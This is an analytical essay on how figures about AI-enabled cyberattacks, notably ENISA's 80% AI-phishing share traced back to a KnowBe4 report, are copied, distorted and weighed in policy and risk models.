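ENISA has published a yearly report on cyber threats since 2013. ENISA (2025) wrote in its methodology that these reports use publicly available data and give an "independent view" of threats. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, analysed 4,875 incidents affecting the EU between July 2024 and June 2025.

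The official report gives an AI share of over 80% in two places. The first claim, in a section on AI, is that "reportedly over 80% of all phishing emails identified" between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent". Its only footnote, number 70, cites KnowBe4's report. The second, in the executive summary, is that AI-supported phishing campaigns reportedly made up over 80% of "observed social engineering activity worldwide". That sentence has no footnote, but it almost certainly comes from the same KnowBe4 figure, since the share and the period match.

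ENISA announced the report in *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, which repeats the sentence from the summary without a source. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* and CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe* then present the number as ENISA's own. CADE's article also leaves out "reportedly" and applies the share to "social engineering incidents globally".

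On 17 October 2025, KnowBe4 published *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe*. The post quotes ENISA's announcement at length, including the 80% sentence, but does not mention that KnowBe4 had supplied the number. It ends with an advertisement for one of the company's anti-phishing products.

| Publication | What the share describes | What changed |
|---|---|---|
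| KnowBe4, March 2025 | Phishing emails that its Defend product detected, with "some use of AI" | – |
| Boutemeur and colleagues, section on AI | "all phishing emails identified", with AI used "to some extent" | No mention of the product or its customers |
| Boutemeur and colleagues, executive summary | "observed social engineering activity worldwide" | Emails became social engineering; "to some extent" and the footnote disappeared |
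| ENISA, announcement | The same | No footnotes anywhere on the page |
| CADE | "social engineering incidents globally" | "Reportedly" and "observed" disappeared |
| KnowBe4, October 2025 | ENISA's wording, quoted | ENISA appears to be the source |

The section on AI stays fairly close to the original. It keeps the dates and the vague phrase "some use", and the word "identified" hints that somebody had to detect the emails. But readers can't tell that a single company identified them, or that the company saw only its own customers' email.

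The executive summary changes the claim much more, by extending it to all social engineering. Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up information or access, and it includes phone calls, text messages and fake job offers as well as email. KnowBe4's figure covers only email. If phishing emails made up 70% of all social engineering and 82.6% of them involved AI, those involving AI would be 58% of the total. For the overall share to exceed 80%, AI would also have to be involved in about 74% of the rest, which KnowBe4 did not measure.

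Data on email attacks is a poor guide to other kinds of attack, because attackers change their methods. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* found that targeted phishing emails fell from 41% to 31% of attempts to get into EU institutions' systems, while voice phishing and several other techniques became more prominent.

The summary also refers to "campaigns" instead of emails. If one campaign that used AI consisted of 8,300 emails, and nine that didn't totaled 1,700, AI would be involved in 83% of the emails but only 10% of the campaigns.

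ENISA's next edition makes the 80% look even less likely. In a sentence about social engineering in 2025, ENISA (2026) put phishing campaigns at 77.8%. If that is phishing's share of social engineering, AI-supported phishing alone could not have exceeded 80%. The comparison isn't exact, because the 77.8% comes from incidents affecting the EU during 2025 and the earlier claim was about the whole world.

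The word "observed" adds to the confusion. Elsewhere in the 2025 report, Boutemeur and colleagues used it for ENISA's own data, as when they wrote that phishing was the way in for about 60% of observed cases. A reader could easily assume that ENISA had also observed the 80%, but a collection of 4,875 incidents in the EU can't show how much of the world's social engineering uses AI.

CADE's switch to "incidents" also changes the claim considerably. The glossary in ENISA's report defines a cyber incident as an event that compromises systems, networks or data, so a phishing email that a filter stops does not count.

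The summary contains the least supported number and is also more dramatic than the section it summarises. It describes AI as "a defining element of the threat landscape", whereas the section is titled "Predictable use of AI". In that section, Boutemeur and colleagues wrote that hackers linked to China, Iran and North Korea used AI services primarily as research assistants. Boutemeur's team was more worried about malicious AI systems that criminals run on their own servers, which had begun to appear in early 2025.

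ENISA could have avoided most of this with one sentence: "KnowBe4, a security company, reported some use of AI in 82.6% of the phishing emails its product detected from September 2024 to February 2025, but did not publish its method." This is longer than the sentence in the summary, but anyone who copied it would also copy the number's limits.

### What ENISA did tell its readers

Boutemeur and colleagues warned that the open sources and voluntarily shared information behind their data "do not constitute a complete picture", and that more reports of a threat may reflect the audience's interest rather than an increase in attacks. They noted that some types of attack become public much faster than others. Ransomware gangs often announce their own attacks, while reports of espionage can appear six months to more than four years later. They also tried not to inflate the totals when an incident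 affected an organisation that works in several sectors.

These warnings are mostly about how ENISA collects incidents, so they don't help readers judge how much to trust a vendor's percentage. The report says its authors cite primary sources as far as possible, and they did for the 80% figure. Footnote 70 cites KnowBe4's own report rather than a news article about it, so readers can go directly from the footnote to the origin. Microsoft's 54% click rate for AI phishing can be traced in a similar way, because a widely quoted report has a reference at the back to the experiment.

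"Reportedly" is also a caveat. Boutemeur and colleagues explained that they use probability words to separate ENISA's assessments from what other sources reported, so an attentive reader can work out that somebody else made the 80% claim. But the reader can't tell from "reportedly" who made the claim or how likely ENISA thought it was to be true, and anyone repeating the claim can easily leave the word out. At least one writer passed on the more careful version. Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* quotes the narrower sentence from the section on AI, with "reportedly" and "to some extent" intact.

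The rest of the section on AI also relies heavily on companies. Of its 34 footnotes, about 30 link to the websites of security or technology firms, and only one links to a public body, the EU police agency Europol. This is hard to avoid, because companies publish most of the available research on new malware and scams. Much of that research is easier to check than KnowBe4's percentage, since descriptions of malware often include technical details that other researchers can compare with their own samples. But an agency's report is only partly independent evidence if most of its observations come from companies.

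### Why repetition adds so little

Circular citation misleads people because five publications that copy one source look like five independent confirmations. Suppose a reader triples the odds that a number is right whenever a separate team confirms it with separate data. Five such confirmations raise the odds by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the five publications all copy one team, the odds should rise only threefold.

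ENISA's use of the figure would add some evidence if the agency had examined KnowBe4's detection method and found it sound. The passage about phishing gives no sign that it did, and KnowBe4 had not published the error rates outsiders would need to judge the method. ENISA's endorsement therefore gave the figure more authority without adding information about phishing emails.

KnowBe4's October post may have been an honest mistake. It quotes the announcement, which has no footnotes, so its writer may not have realised that the number came from their own company. In the same month, KnowBe4 also published a new figure of 84% for 2025. Whether or not the post was a mistake, a reader who saw both figures could reasonably conclude that a government agency had independently arrived at nearly the same result as KnowBe4.

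A paper can also cite an official source for a claim the source doesn't make. Siegel and colleagues called the ransomware gangs LockBit, RansomHub and ALPHV AI-enabled and cited US government advisories as references, but the agencies had not reported that any of the three used AI. Checking only that a respected institution is named would miss both problems.

### Twenty-six wrong footnotes

Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious of two ENISA reports from autumn 2025 because many passages seemed inconclusive and many links did not work. The magazine Der Spiegel counted 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 (5.3%) in one of the reports, according to Heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. A journalist who posts as hatr and interviewed one of the researchers identified that report as the 2025 Threat Landscape.

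A dead link is weak evidence of AI use, because websites often move or delete pages. The researchers found better evidence in the wording of the links. One supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group and contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard and is strict about using its own names. A chatbot trained on many articles about APT29 could easily invent such an address, but nobody could get it by copying a real one from a browser.

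ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and took responsibility for them. It attributed them to human error and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". This could be true even though the errors look invented, because a chatbot asked only to tidy a list of references may rewrite the web addresses in it. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, objected that a public authority whose job is to issue traceable reports had failed to do so, when a single click would have exposed each error.

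A claim can be true even if its footnote is wrong. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, opens by describing ENISA's report as one of three official documents "built partly on research that did not exist". It then describes the ENISA references more cautiously, as "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous". Some of the 26 faulty footnotes may give the wrong address for a real article. Readers can't check the claims attached to them until someone finds the right source.

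ENISA's report now lists edits to its references in December 2025 and January 2026, but the January version still has both 80% sentences. The AI errors don't explain the 80% figure, because footnote 70 links to a real KnowBe4 report that does contain the 82.6% figure. A check for broken links would miss the problem. A reader would have to open the source and compare it with the sentence to find it, and the executive summary doesn't link to the source.

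Nobody has published evidence that an AI tool wrote the exaggerated summary, though one could have, since chatbots sometimes broaden claims when they shorten a text. Journalists and companies were turning narrow results into general ones long before chatbots existed.

ENISA states in a new disclaimer in its September 2026 edition that it made limited use of AI to collect and process data, that experts reviewed all the output, and that the report contains no AI-generated content. It also states that all references were accessible at the time of publication. This addresses the fault the researchers found, but an accessible source may still not support the claim it is cited for.

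The new edition's summary describes the "continued integration of artificial intelligence" into malicious activity in 2025, without giving a percentage in that sentence. In its press release, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, ENISA also forecasts growing use of new AI models in malicious operations. By November its warnings had become stronger, and Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reports that ENISA also saw AI shortening the time attackers need to exploit weaknesses. An agency can issue such a warning without citing an unsupported percentage, and the attacks of autumn 2026 support it better than KnowBe4's figure did.

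Fabricated citations have appeared in other governments' documents. CISAC reports that South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. In the United States, a government health assessment cited studies that did not exist. The Washington Post found that dozens of the assessment's footnotes contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations.

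### Figures in academic papers

A 2025 scholarly paper that cites SlashNext's 1,265% increase in phishing also contains a leftover chatbot marker, which suggests that a chatbot supplied or formatted the reference. SlashNext did announce the figure, but it's possible that nobody opened the press release before citing it. The release compares two periods and doesn't measure ChatGPT's effect.

A survey paper from July 2026 lists "LLM-assisted malware" at 2% in 2021 and 50% in 2025. It attributes the numbers to Cybersecurity Ventures, a publisher best known for forecasting the cost of cybercrime. The publisher's name alone doesn't show whether the 50% comes from a count of malicious programs, an opinion survey or a forecast made before 2025. Each would require different evidence, but listing the 2021 and 2025 figures side by side in a table makes them look like measurements whatever their origin.

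The 2% for 2021 is especially hard to believe. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and few people had access to a language model that could write working code. Measuring the share would require a representative sample of that year's malware and a reliable way to recognise AI-written code in it, which would be difficult even today. The 50% for 2025 has the same problem. AI was certainly helping some criminals write malware by then, but no known method could reliably separate AI-written malware from the rest.

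Peer reviewers often overlook such numbers because they concentrate on a technical paper's new method or experiment, and a statistic in the introduction or a background table seldom affects the result. A later author can then cite the paper instead of the company, which makes the figure look academic. A figure from a press release can end up in a literature review this way without anyone having examined the data.

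Academic publishing still has an advantage over an announcement because authors have to list their sources, which usually lets a reader trace a doubtful number back one step. For a number like the 50%, a useful citation would name the original document and quote its description of what was counted, instead of giving only a publisher's name.

### Judgements that readers can't trace

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which gives judgements about the future instead of percentages of past attacks. The report combines secret intelligence with information from industry, academics and public sources, and attaches a standard expression of probability to each main judgement. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" means 80–90%, "likely" means 55–75%, "realistic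 possibility" means 40–50%, and "unlikely" means 25–35%.

The agency judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking operations more effective and efficient. It considered advanced attacks automated from start to finish unlikely before 2027, and expected skilled people would have to stay involved.

Readers can't check the reasons for these judgements because they can't see the intelligence. They also can't rule out circular citation, since nobody outside the agency could find out whether an analyst gave weight to an industry report based on KnowBe4's figure. Secrecy can help intelligence services learn about attackers' plans and tools that never appear in a vendor's data, but readers have to trust that the agency used this advantage well.

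They can check the predictions afterwards, provided the agency defined the outcome clearly enough. A long record is more informative than one result, because an event with a 30% probability will still happen about three times in ten. If an agency calls 20 different outcomes "highly likely", about 16 to 18 of them should occur. If only ten do, the agency has been overconfident.

Whether the agency's judgement about automated attacks was right depends heavily on definitions. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, Claude did most of the tactical work, but people chose the targets and approved important steps. This fits the agency's expectation that people would stay involved. In December 2026, OpenAI's models took over AISI's hardened test network without help, but this was a test with no active defenders. Neither event settles the question. If an AI agent breaks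 into a real company after a person has typed one instruction, analysts could still disagree about whether the attack was "fully automated" or "advanced".

The appendix to ENISA's 2025 report also has a scale of probability words. Boutemeur and colleagues could have used it to say how likely they thought it was that AI was involved in most phishing, which would have given readers ENISA's own judgement to check later against better data. Instead they wrote "reportedly", which doesn't commit the agency to a position.

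### References that readers can follow

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises published research and gives references for its claims. It concludes that criminals and state-backed hackers are actively using AI, but that it is uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. The distinction matters because people often take a good answer to one question as an answer to the other.

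A reader can follow each reference, see what the original researchers measured, and object if the summary overstates it. This check reveals the problem with ENISA's 80% and requires no special access, but it can't improve the underlying evidence. Much of what the public knows about attackers' use of AI comes from AI developers' reports on misuse of their own models, and those reports are based on logs that only the company can read.

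The first edition of the report, from January 2025, puts an asterisk on every reference that an AI company published and on every preprint with at least half of its authors at such companies. This lets readers see whether a claim rests on a company's account of its own products. A security vendor such as KnowBe4 would not necessarily get an asterisk, because the rule covers AI companies. If the rule also covered every company that sells a defence against the threat it is measuring, ENISA's footnote 70 would have had one.

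## How should policy and risk forecasts weigh this evidence?

Weak figures can justify a warning or a cheap precaution, but they shouldn't determine the size of a budget or go into a loss forecast unchanged. How much weight to give a figure depends on what its producer could observe and how much the decision would change if the figure were wrong.

### Comparing the four producers

| Producer | What it observes | Usual direction of error | Delay | Can outsiders check? |
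|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Attacks that their products detect at paying customers | Often too high for growth and AI's share; too low for victims who can't pay | One to three months | Technical traces often, percentages rarely |
| AI developers | Accounts and conversations on their own models | Too low for total AI use, because they can't see open models | About two months | Rarely |
| Academics | Controlled tests, and attack data from vendors | Either way for effects; too low for current AI, which improves before publication | Six months to two years | Usually |
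| Governments | Complaints, breach reports, investigations and intelligence | Too low for counts; possibly too high for warnings | Days for an alert, a year or more for annual totals | Counts partly, intelligence no |

SlashNext published its 1,265% figure about a month after its data ended, and Anthropic reported the espionage campaign about two months after detecting it, while the FBI's totals for 2025 came out in 2026. The organizations that see a change first therefore tend to be the ones whose numbers are hardest for outsiders to check.

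If published figures usually err in one direction, that is a reason to check each one more closely, but not to adjust them all by the same amount. Halving every vendor percentage would make Barracuda's estimate that 51% of spam is AI-generated less accurate, because that estimate is probably too low.

### Grading a source and grading a claim

Intelligence analysts use the Admiralty code to grade a source and its information separately. They grade the source's record with a letter from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable"), or F if they can't judge it. They grade the information with a number from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"), or 6 if they can't judge its truth.

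KnowBe4's claim that 82.6% of phishing emails use AI might get C6. The company has telemetry and has published good analyses of individual campaigns, but it changed its figure for 2024 without explanation, so "fairly reliable" (C) seems reasonable. The number has to be 6 ("truth cannot be judged") because KnowBe4 hasn't published its error rates. A 5 ("improbable") would be wrong, since the true share could well be about 80%.

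ENISA may deserve a higher reliability letter than KnowBe4, but its version of the claim still gets a 6 for credibility. An analyst who mistook ENISA's report for a second, independent source might give the claim a 1. The code's usefulness therefore depends on how carefully analysts check sources, and two analysts can assign different letters without having to explain why.

GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to rate evidence about treatments, requires reviewers to give reasons for their ratings. Reviewers rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise it, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large or grows with the dose, or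 if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

Here is a grade for the claim that employees will click on AI-written phishing 4.5 times as often as on human-written phishing, based on the experiment with 101 people:

| Reason | Certainty |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned people to groups at random | High |
| Imprecision: one more click in the control group would have cut the ratio from 4.7 to 3.5 | Moderate |
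| Indirectness: the participants were university volunteers, not employees | Low |
| Indirectness: the comparison was with one generic spam email, not with skilled human writing | Very low |

The same experiment gives better evidence for a different claim, that tailored emails work better than the generic email it tested. GRADE rates the evidence for a claim rather than a study as a whole, so it is useful for statistics that change meaning as people repeat them.

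GRADE also allows reviewers to raise the rating of observational evidence by up to two levels when an effect is larger than fivefold. Japan's breach reports in October 2026 arrived at roughly eight times the spring rate or more. One break-in at a supplier can produce many reports, so a cautious reviewer might go up only one level, to moderate certainty that breaches rose, but certainty that AI caused the rise would stay low.

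### What another report adds

Reports that copy one source add almost nothing, as the spread of ENISA's 80% showed. A reader can calculate the difference using odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% belief means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each new report changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the starting odds are 0.25, a probability of 20%. If three independent teams each produce a report with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, a probability of 87%. If two of the reports copy the third, each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it would contain the same sentence whether or not the claim was true. The odds are then 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%.

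Many real cases lie in between. A journalist who asks the vendor how it counted adds some evidence, even without new data. If the two later reports each had a ratio of 1.2, the probability would reach 52%, still far below 87%.

### What one bad ratio does to a forecast

A hypothetical organisation expects 100 successful phishing attacks a year at $50,000 each, and assumes attackers will now switch to AI. A supplier offers a defence that costs $5 million a year and would stop half the attacks. The ratios below come from the phishing trials. Microsoft's comparison with generic spam gives 4.5, Hoxhunt's comparison with its own specialists gives 1.24, and a ratio of 1 means that AI does no better than skilled people.

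| Uplift ratio | Successful attacks | Losses | Saved by the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 450 | $22.5 million | $11.25 million |
| 1.24 | 124 | $6.2 million | $3.1 million |
| 1 | 100 | $5 million | $2.5 million |

The defence pays for itself only with the first ratio. It breaks even at a ratio of 2, so the organisation needs to know whether the uplift is above or below 2, not its exact size. It would also have to ask whether clicks lead to successful attacks at a constant rate, which none of the trials measured.

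The forecast makes another hidden assumption, that nobody was using AI when the organisation counted its 100 attacks. If a share *a* of phishing emails already used AI, and AI makes an email *r* times as effective, a complete switch to AI multiplies successful attacks by:

*r* / (1 + *a*(*r* − 1))

If AI-written emails are 4.5 times as effective and half of emails already use AI, successful attacks would rise from 100 to 164 when the rest switch. If 82.6% already use AI, as KnowBe4 reports, they would rise only to 116. So if both headline numbers are right, most of the increase has already happened. A forecaster who cites the 82.6% to show that AI use is widespread and then multiplies this year's losses by 4.5 counts the same effect twice.

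### How published models estimate the risk

Several groups have built more detailed forecasts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts this approach among the few methods the field can build on.

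Each of the nine models multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To get the probability, the researchers split an attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of hacking tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. For ransomware against small businesses without AI, they estimated that attackers get into a vulnerable system 60% of the time, then run their own code 50% of the time, then gain administrator rights 70% of the time, and so on. The product of all the steps is 6.4%, which gives a baseline of:

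10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Small errors compound in such a chain. Nine of the steps have a probability below 100%, and if each of those estimates were 10% too high, the product would be about 2.4 times the correct value.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked experts to imagine attackers whose AI can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid people to find. For each step, the experts estimated the attackers' chance of success with such an AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that experts had to use judgement, not a formula, to convert test scores into probabilities because no cybersecurity benchmark at the time linked particular scores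 to concrete threats.

Some of these links are tenuous. The model uses Cybench to estimate how AI affects ransom negotiations, on the grounds that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well the attackers can encrypt files. The researchers acknowledged that neither benchmark suited this step.

The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. They then discussed the results together and estimated again. This took so much work that the human panel covered only the small-business ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

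In the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, their estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. The human panel's estimated increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Humans also made odd estimates, such as one expert's value that was three times lower than the baseline.

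*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests language models as substitute experts by having them estimate how often AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, where the right answers are known. It also compares the models' estimates with those of human panels. Accurate estimates would show that a language model can predict benchmark scores, which is easier to verify than a prediction of what ransomware will cost.

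The results for small-business ransomware, based on the simulated experts, are very wide:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, and the two ranges overlap almost completely. This overlap doesn't mean that better AI makes no difference, because much of the uncertainty, such as how many gangs exist, affects both rows equally. The ratio between the rows may therefore be more reliable than either total. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggested using the results to compare and rank risks.

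In two of the nine scenarios, including state espionage, the estimated risk fell when attackers got AI. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of 2025 could mislead skilled hackers, but part of the fall comes from the method. Their ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average.

### Vendor figures inside the models

Vendor statistics enter these models mainly through the baseline. The estimate of ten gangs starts from LockBit, which had 193 affiliates at its peak. Murray and colleagues used this figure to guess that the main ransomware operations had 700 affiliates in total, about 200 of which were organised groups. They then multiplied the number of groups by the share that attack small businesses, the share that both steal and encrypt data, and the share that get in through software flaws. Their final range was 1 to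 40 gangs.

Counts of attempted attacks can be very misleading when "attack" is undefined. One published total of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would mean about 500 a day for every criminal involved, which the researchers did not find credible. Their own three estimates for a ten-person gang were 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year, and they settled on 200.

The $650,000 recovery cost makes up about four-fifths of the damage per attack and comes from a survey by Sophos, a security vendor. In the previous year's survey, Sophos asked companies about their most significant ransomware attack. If the later survey did the same, the average overstates the cost of a typical attack. Florêncio and Herley's warning about extreme answers in loss surveys applies here too. The modellers did much better than most people who quote such figures, because they published every step, so anyone can replace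 the $650,000 and recalculate.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2026), proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when AI makes cyber risk intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. The paper uses phishing as its example and collects findings that could be used to estimate these probabilities.

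Their evidence includes the 54% and 12% click rates. They mentioned that human experts matched the AI, but called the 12% the success rate for "traditional attacks". They also reported that APWG's count of phishing sites rose 311% between spring 2020 and spring 2025. The arithmetic is right, but the count was already higher in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, than in spring 2025. The whole net increase came before ChatGPT, so it would be a mistake to enter it in the network as an effect of AI chatbots.

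*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm from releasing a model that can carry out whole attacks. It starts from $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. As evidence of what models can do, it treats results from AISI's simulated company network as success probabilities, so Claude Mythos Preview's six completions in ten attempts become 0.6. An earlier AISI report had given three in ten.

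Anterola and colleagues calculated that a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release allows to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public release would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. That estimate is proportional to the starting figure, whose 90% interval alone would give a range of about $13 billion to $133 billion. They described their inputs as illustrative and acknowledged that the $1 billion figure, which comes from a Californian law, applies to a single incident, while their model adds up a year's harm.

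### Should governments act on weak numbers?

Critics say inflated figures misdirect money and attention. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argued that vendors' choice of cases distorts public policy as well as research. An organisation that believed the 80% ransomware figure might buy an AI defence before dealing with the stolen passwords and unpatched devices that Kevin Beaumont blamed for most break-ins.

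The mechanism is plausible, and the $5 million defence above shows how much one ratio can matter. The critics showed that the ransomware figure was unsupported, but they did not identify a budget or law that had already changed because of it.

Others argue that waiting for good data is more dangerous. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned of AI-powered attacks on advanced systems. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes their statement: "The timeline is not years, it is months". In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies called for collective action in an open letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports their warning that organisations had only months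 to prepare. Britain's cyber chief forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026).

Many of these parties would gain from higher spending on security. The AI developers' interests are more mixed. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe enough. A frightening statement about a model's hacking ability can help convince investors but make governments harder to reassure.

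The argument that tr

ials lag behind AI's capabilities is strong. If AI's time horizon on hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows about fourteenfold in 18 months. A trial that takes that long to run and publish, such as RAND's randomised trial, describes attackers with much weaker tools than those available when it is published.

Events in 2026 also supported the warnings. Within three months of the Five Eyes statement, AI-assisted attacks had begun the marked rise that Britain's NCSC later reported. A government that had waited for a reliable percentage would still be waiting, because none exists. One success doesn't prove that the forecasters are good, since people who warn every year will eventually be right, but sharply improved test results also supported their case.

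Vendors may also see a change first, but that doesn't make their early numbers accurate. The surge in device-code phishing that Huntress reported was probably real and SlashNext's 1,265% figure is doubtful, yet both announcements would have looked equally urgent when they were published. An agency can treat such a number as a warning and ask several other vendors for the same count, per 1,000 mailboxes and over the same months. That would take weeks, while a formal study takes a year or more.

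How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the harm is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. A $1 million measure that would prevent a $20 million loss is worth taking at any probability above 5%, so the government can act without knowing whether the probability is 30% or 80%. It would need to know that before spending $15 million to prevent the same loss, because that measure is worth taking only if the probability is above 75%.

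The people who wanted early action were right about most of what they asked for in 2026, because fixing familiar weaknesses is worthwhile whether 5% or 95% of attacks use AI. The critics' objection is stronger against costly products and lasting laws whose justification depends on the size of a number.

### A real finding with a secret method

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so governments had to act on findings that almost nobody could examine. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography,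 which is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms now in use, but he would not name them. The agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The "Anthropic research" in the headline is a paper on next-generation cryptography that Anthropic had published that Monday, not the findings in the joint statement. By then, a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

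An agency with access can examine what the public can't, so its confirmation can be worth far more than any number of news reports if it did its own check. A reader might have thought there was a 60% chance (odds of 1.5) that the finding was valid before the British agency confirmed it. If British mathematicians had worked through the proof, their agreement might multiply the odds by 20, raising the probability to 97%. If the agency had only passed on an American conclusion, a factor of 1.5 might be fairer, raising it to 69%. Whitehouse did not say publicly which it was. If the reader considers both equally likely, the probability is about 81%.

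Other evidence makes the case much stronger. Two competing companies each found weaknesses. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and would make little sense if they doubted the result. The weaknesses are real, but the Admiralty code's top grade is so strict that the finding would still get a 2 ("probably true") rather than a 1 until a checker who clearly worked independently confirms it.

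Britain has confirmed that the weaknesses are real but hasn't quantified them. The public doesn't know which algorithms are affected, how much cheaper an attack has become or how long it would take. Whitehouse did say that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses and that the threat would remain a matter of national security.

Companies can sometimes prove an attack works without explaining it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two earlier results, an attack on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The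 AES result is harder to verify because the attack, though faster, is still too slow to run. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

If an attack works in practice, outsiders could give the company a key or a message, and the company could return the broken key or a forged signature while keeping its method secret. But this would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it wouldn't work for a weakness that shortens a calculation but still leaves it impossibly long. Governments had good reasons to accept less proof in December.

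Britain didn't need more information for its immediate decision, which was to keep its timetable for moving the highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said the discovery should end any suggestion that the deadlines were optional. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations that their approach needs to keep pace with faster developments in cryptography. Cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the whole system, is useful whichever algorithm turns out to be weak. But a bank deciding whether to shut down a service this month would need to know which algorithm is affected and what resources the attack requires.

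### Which decisions need a precise number?

| Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fix known flaws and protect passwords | No AI statistic |
| Issue a public warning | Evidence of the direction of change and how attacks work |
| Add safeguards to a new AI model | A clear pass or fail on a suitable test |
| Buy a defence at a given price | Evidence that uplift is above or below the break-even point |
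| Set insurance premiums or financial reserves | A good estimate of how often attacks succeed and what they cost |
| Judge whether a law reduced attacks | The same count, made the same way, before and after |

Anterola and colleagues propose a pass-or-fail safety rule under which a developer should strengthen its safeguards once its model's rate of completing AISI's full simulated attack is distinguishable from zero. The rule doesn't depend on their estimate of $500 billion in annual damage or any other loss figure. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, but any single success meets that condition. With one success in ten attempts, for instance, the lower end of a 95% interval is about 0.25%. Requiring it to exceed a higher threshold, such as 5%, would prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule.

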